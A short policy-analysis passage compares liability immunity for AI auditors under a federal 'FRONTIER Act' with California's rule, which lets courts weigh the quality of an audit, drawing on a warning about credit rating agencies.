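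The federal bill gives verifiers immunity because one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt a small auditing organisation, and few would take the work without some protection. But Hadfield and Clark's warning about credit rating agencies applies here, since those agencies also faced little liability for wrong judgements. The FRONTIER Act does add the government oversight that the rating agencies lacked, though it would have to rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence, instead of lawsuits, to keep verifiers careful.

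California's rule is the safest of these as long as nobody has set an acceptable level of risk. Under it, a court can ask what the audit measured and how the system scored, and can give the audit little weight if its standard was poor. Stronger protection for a company would be easier to justify if the company could get it only by keeping the harm in question below a public limit, because an injured person would then at least know what level of safety the company had to meet.
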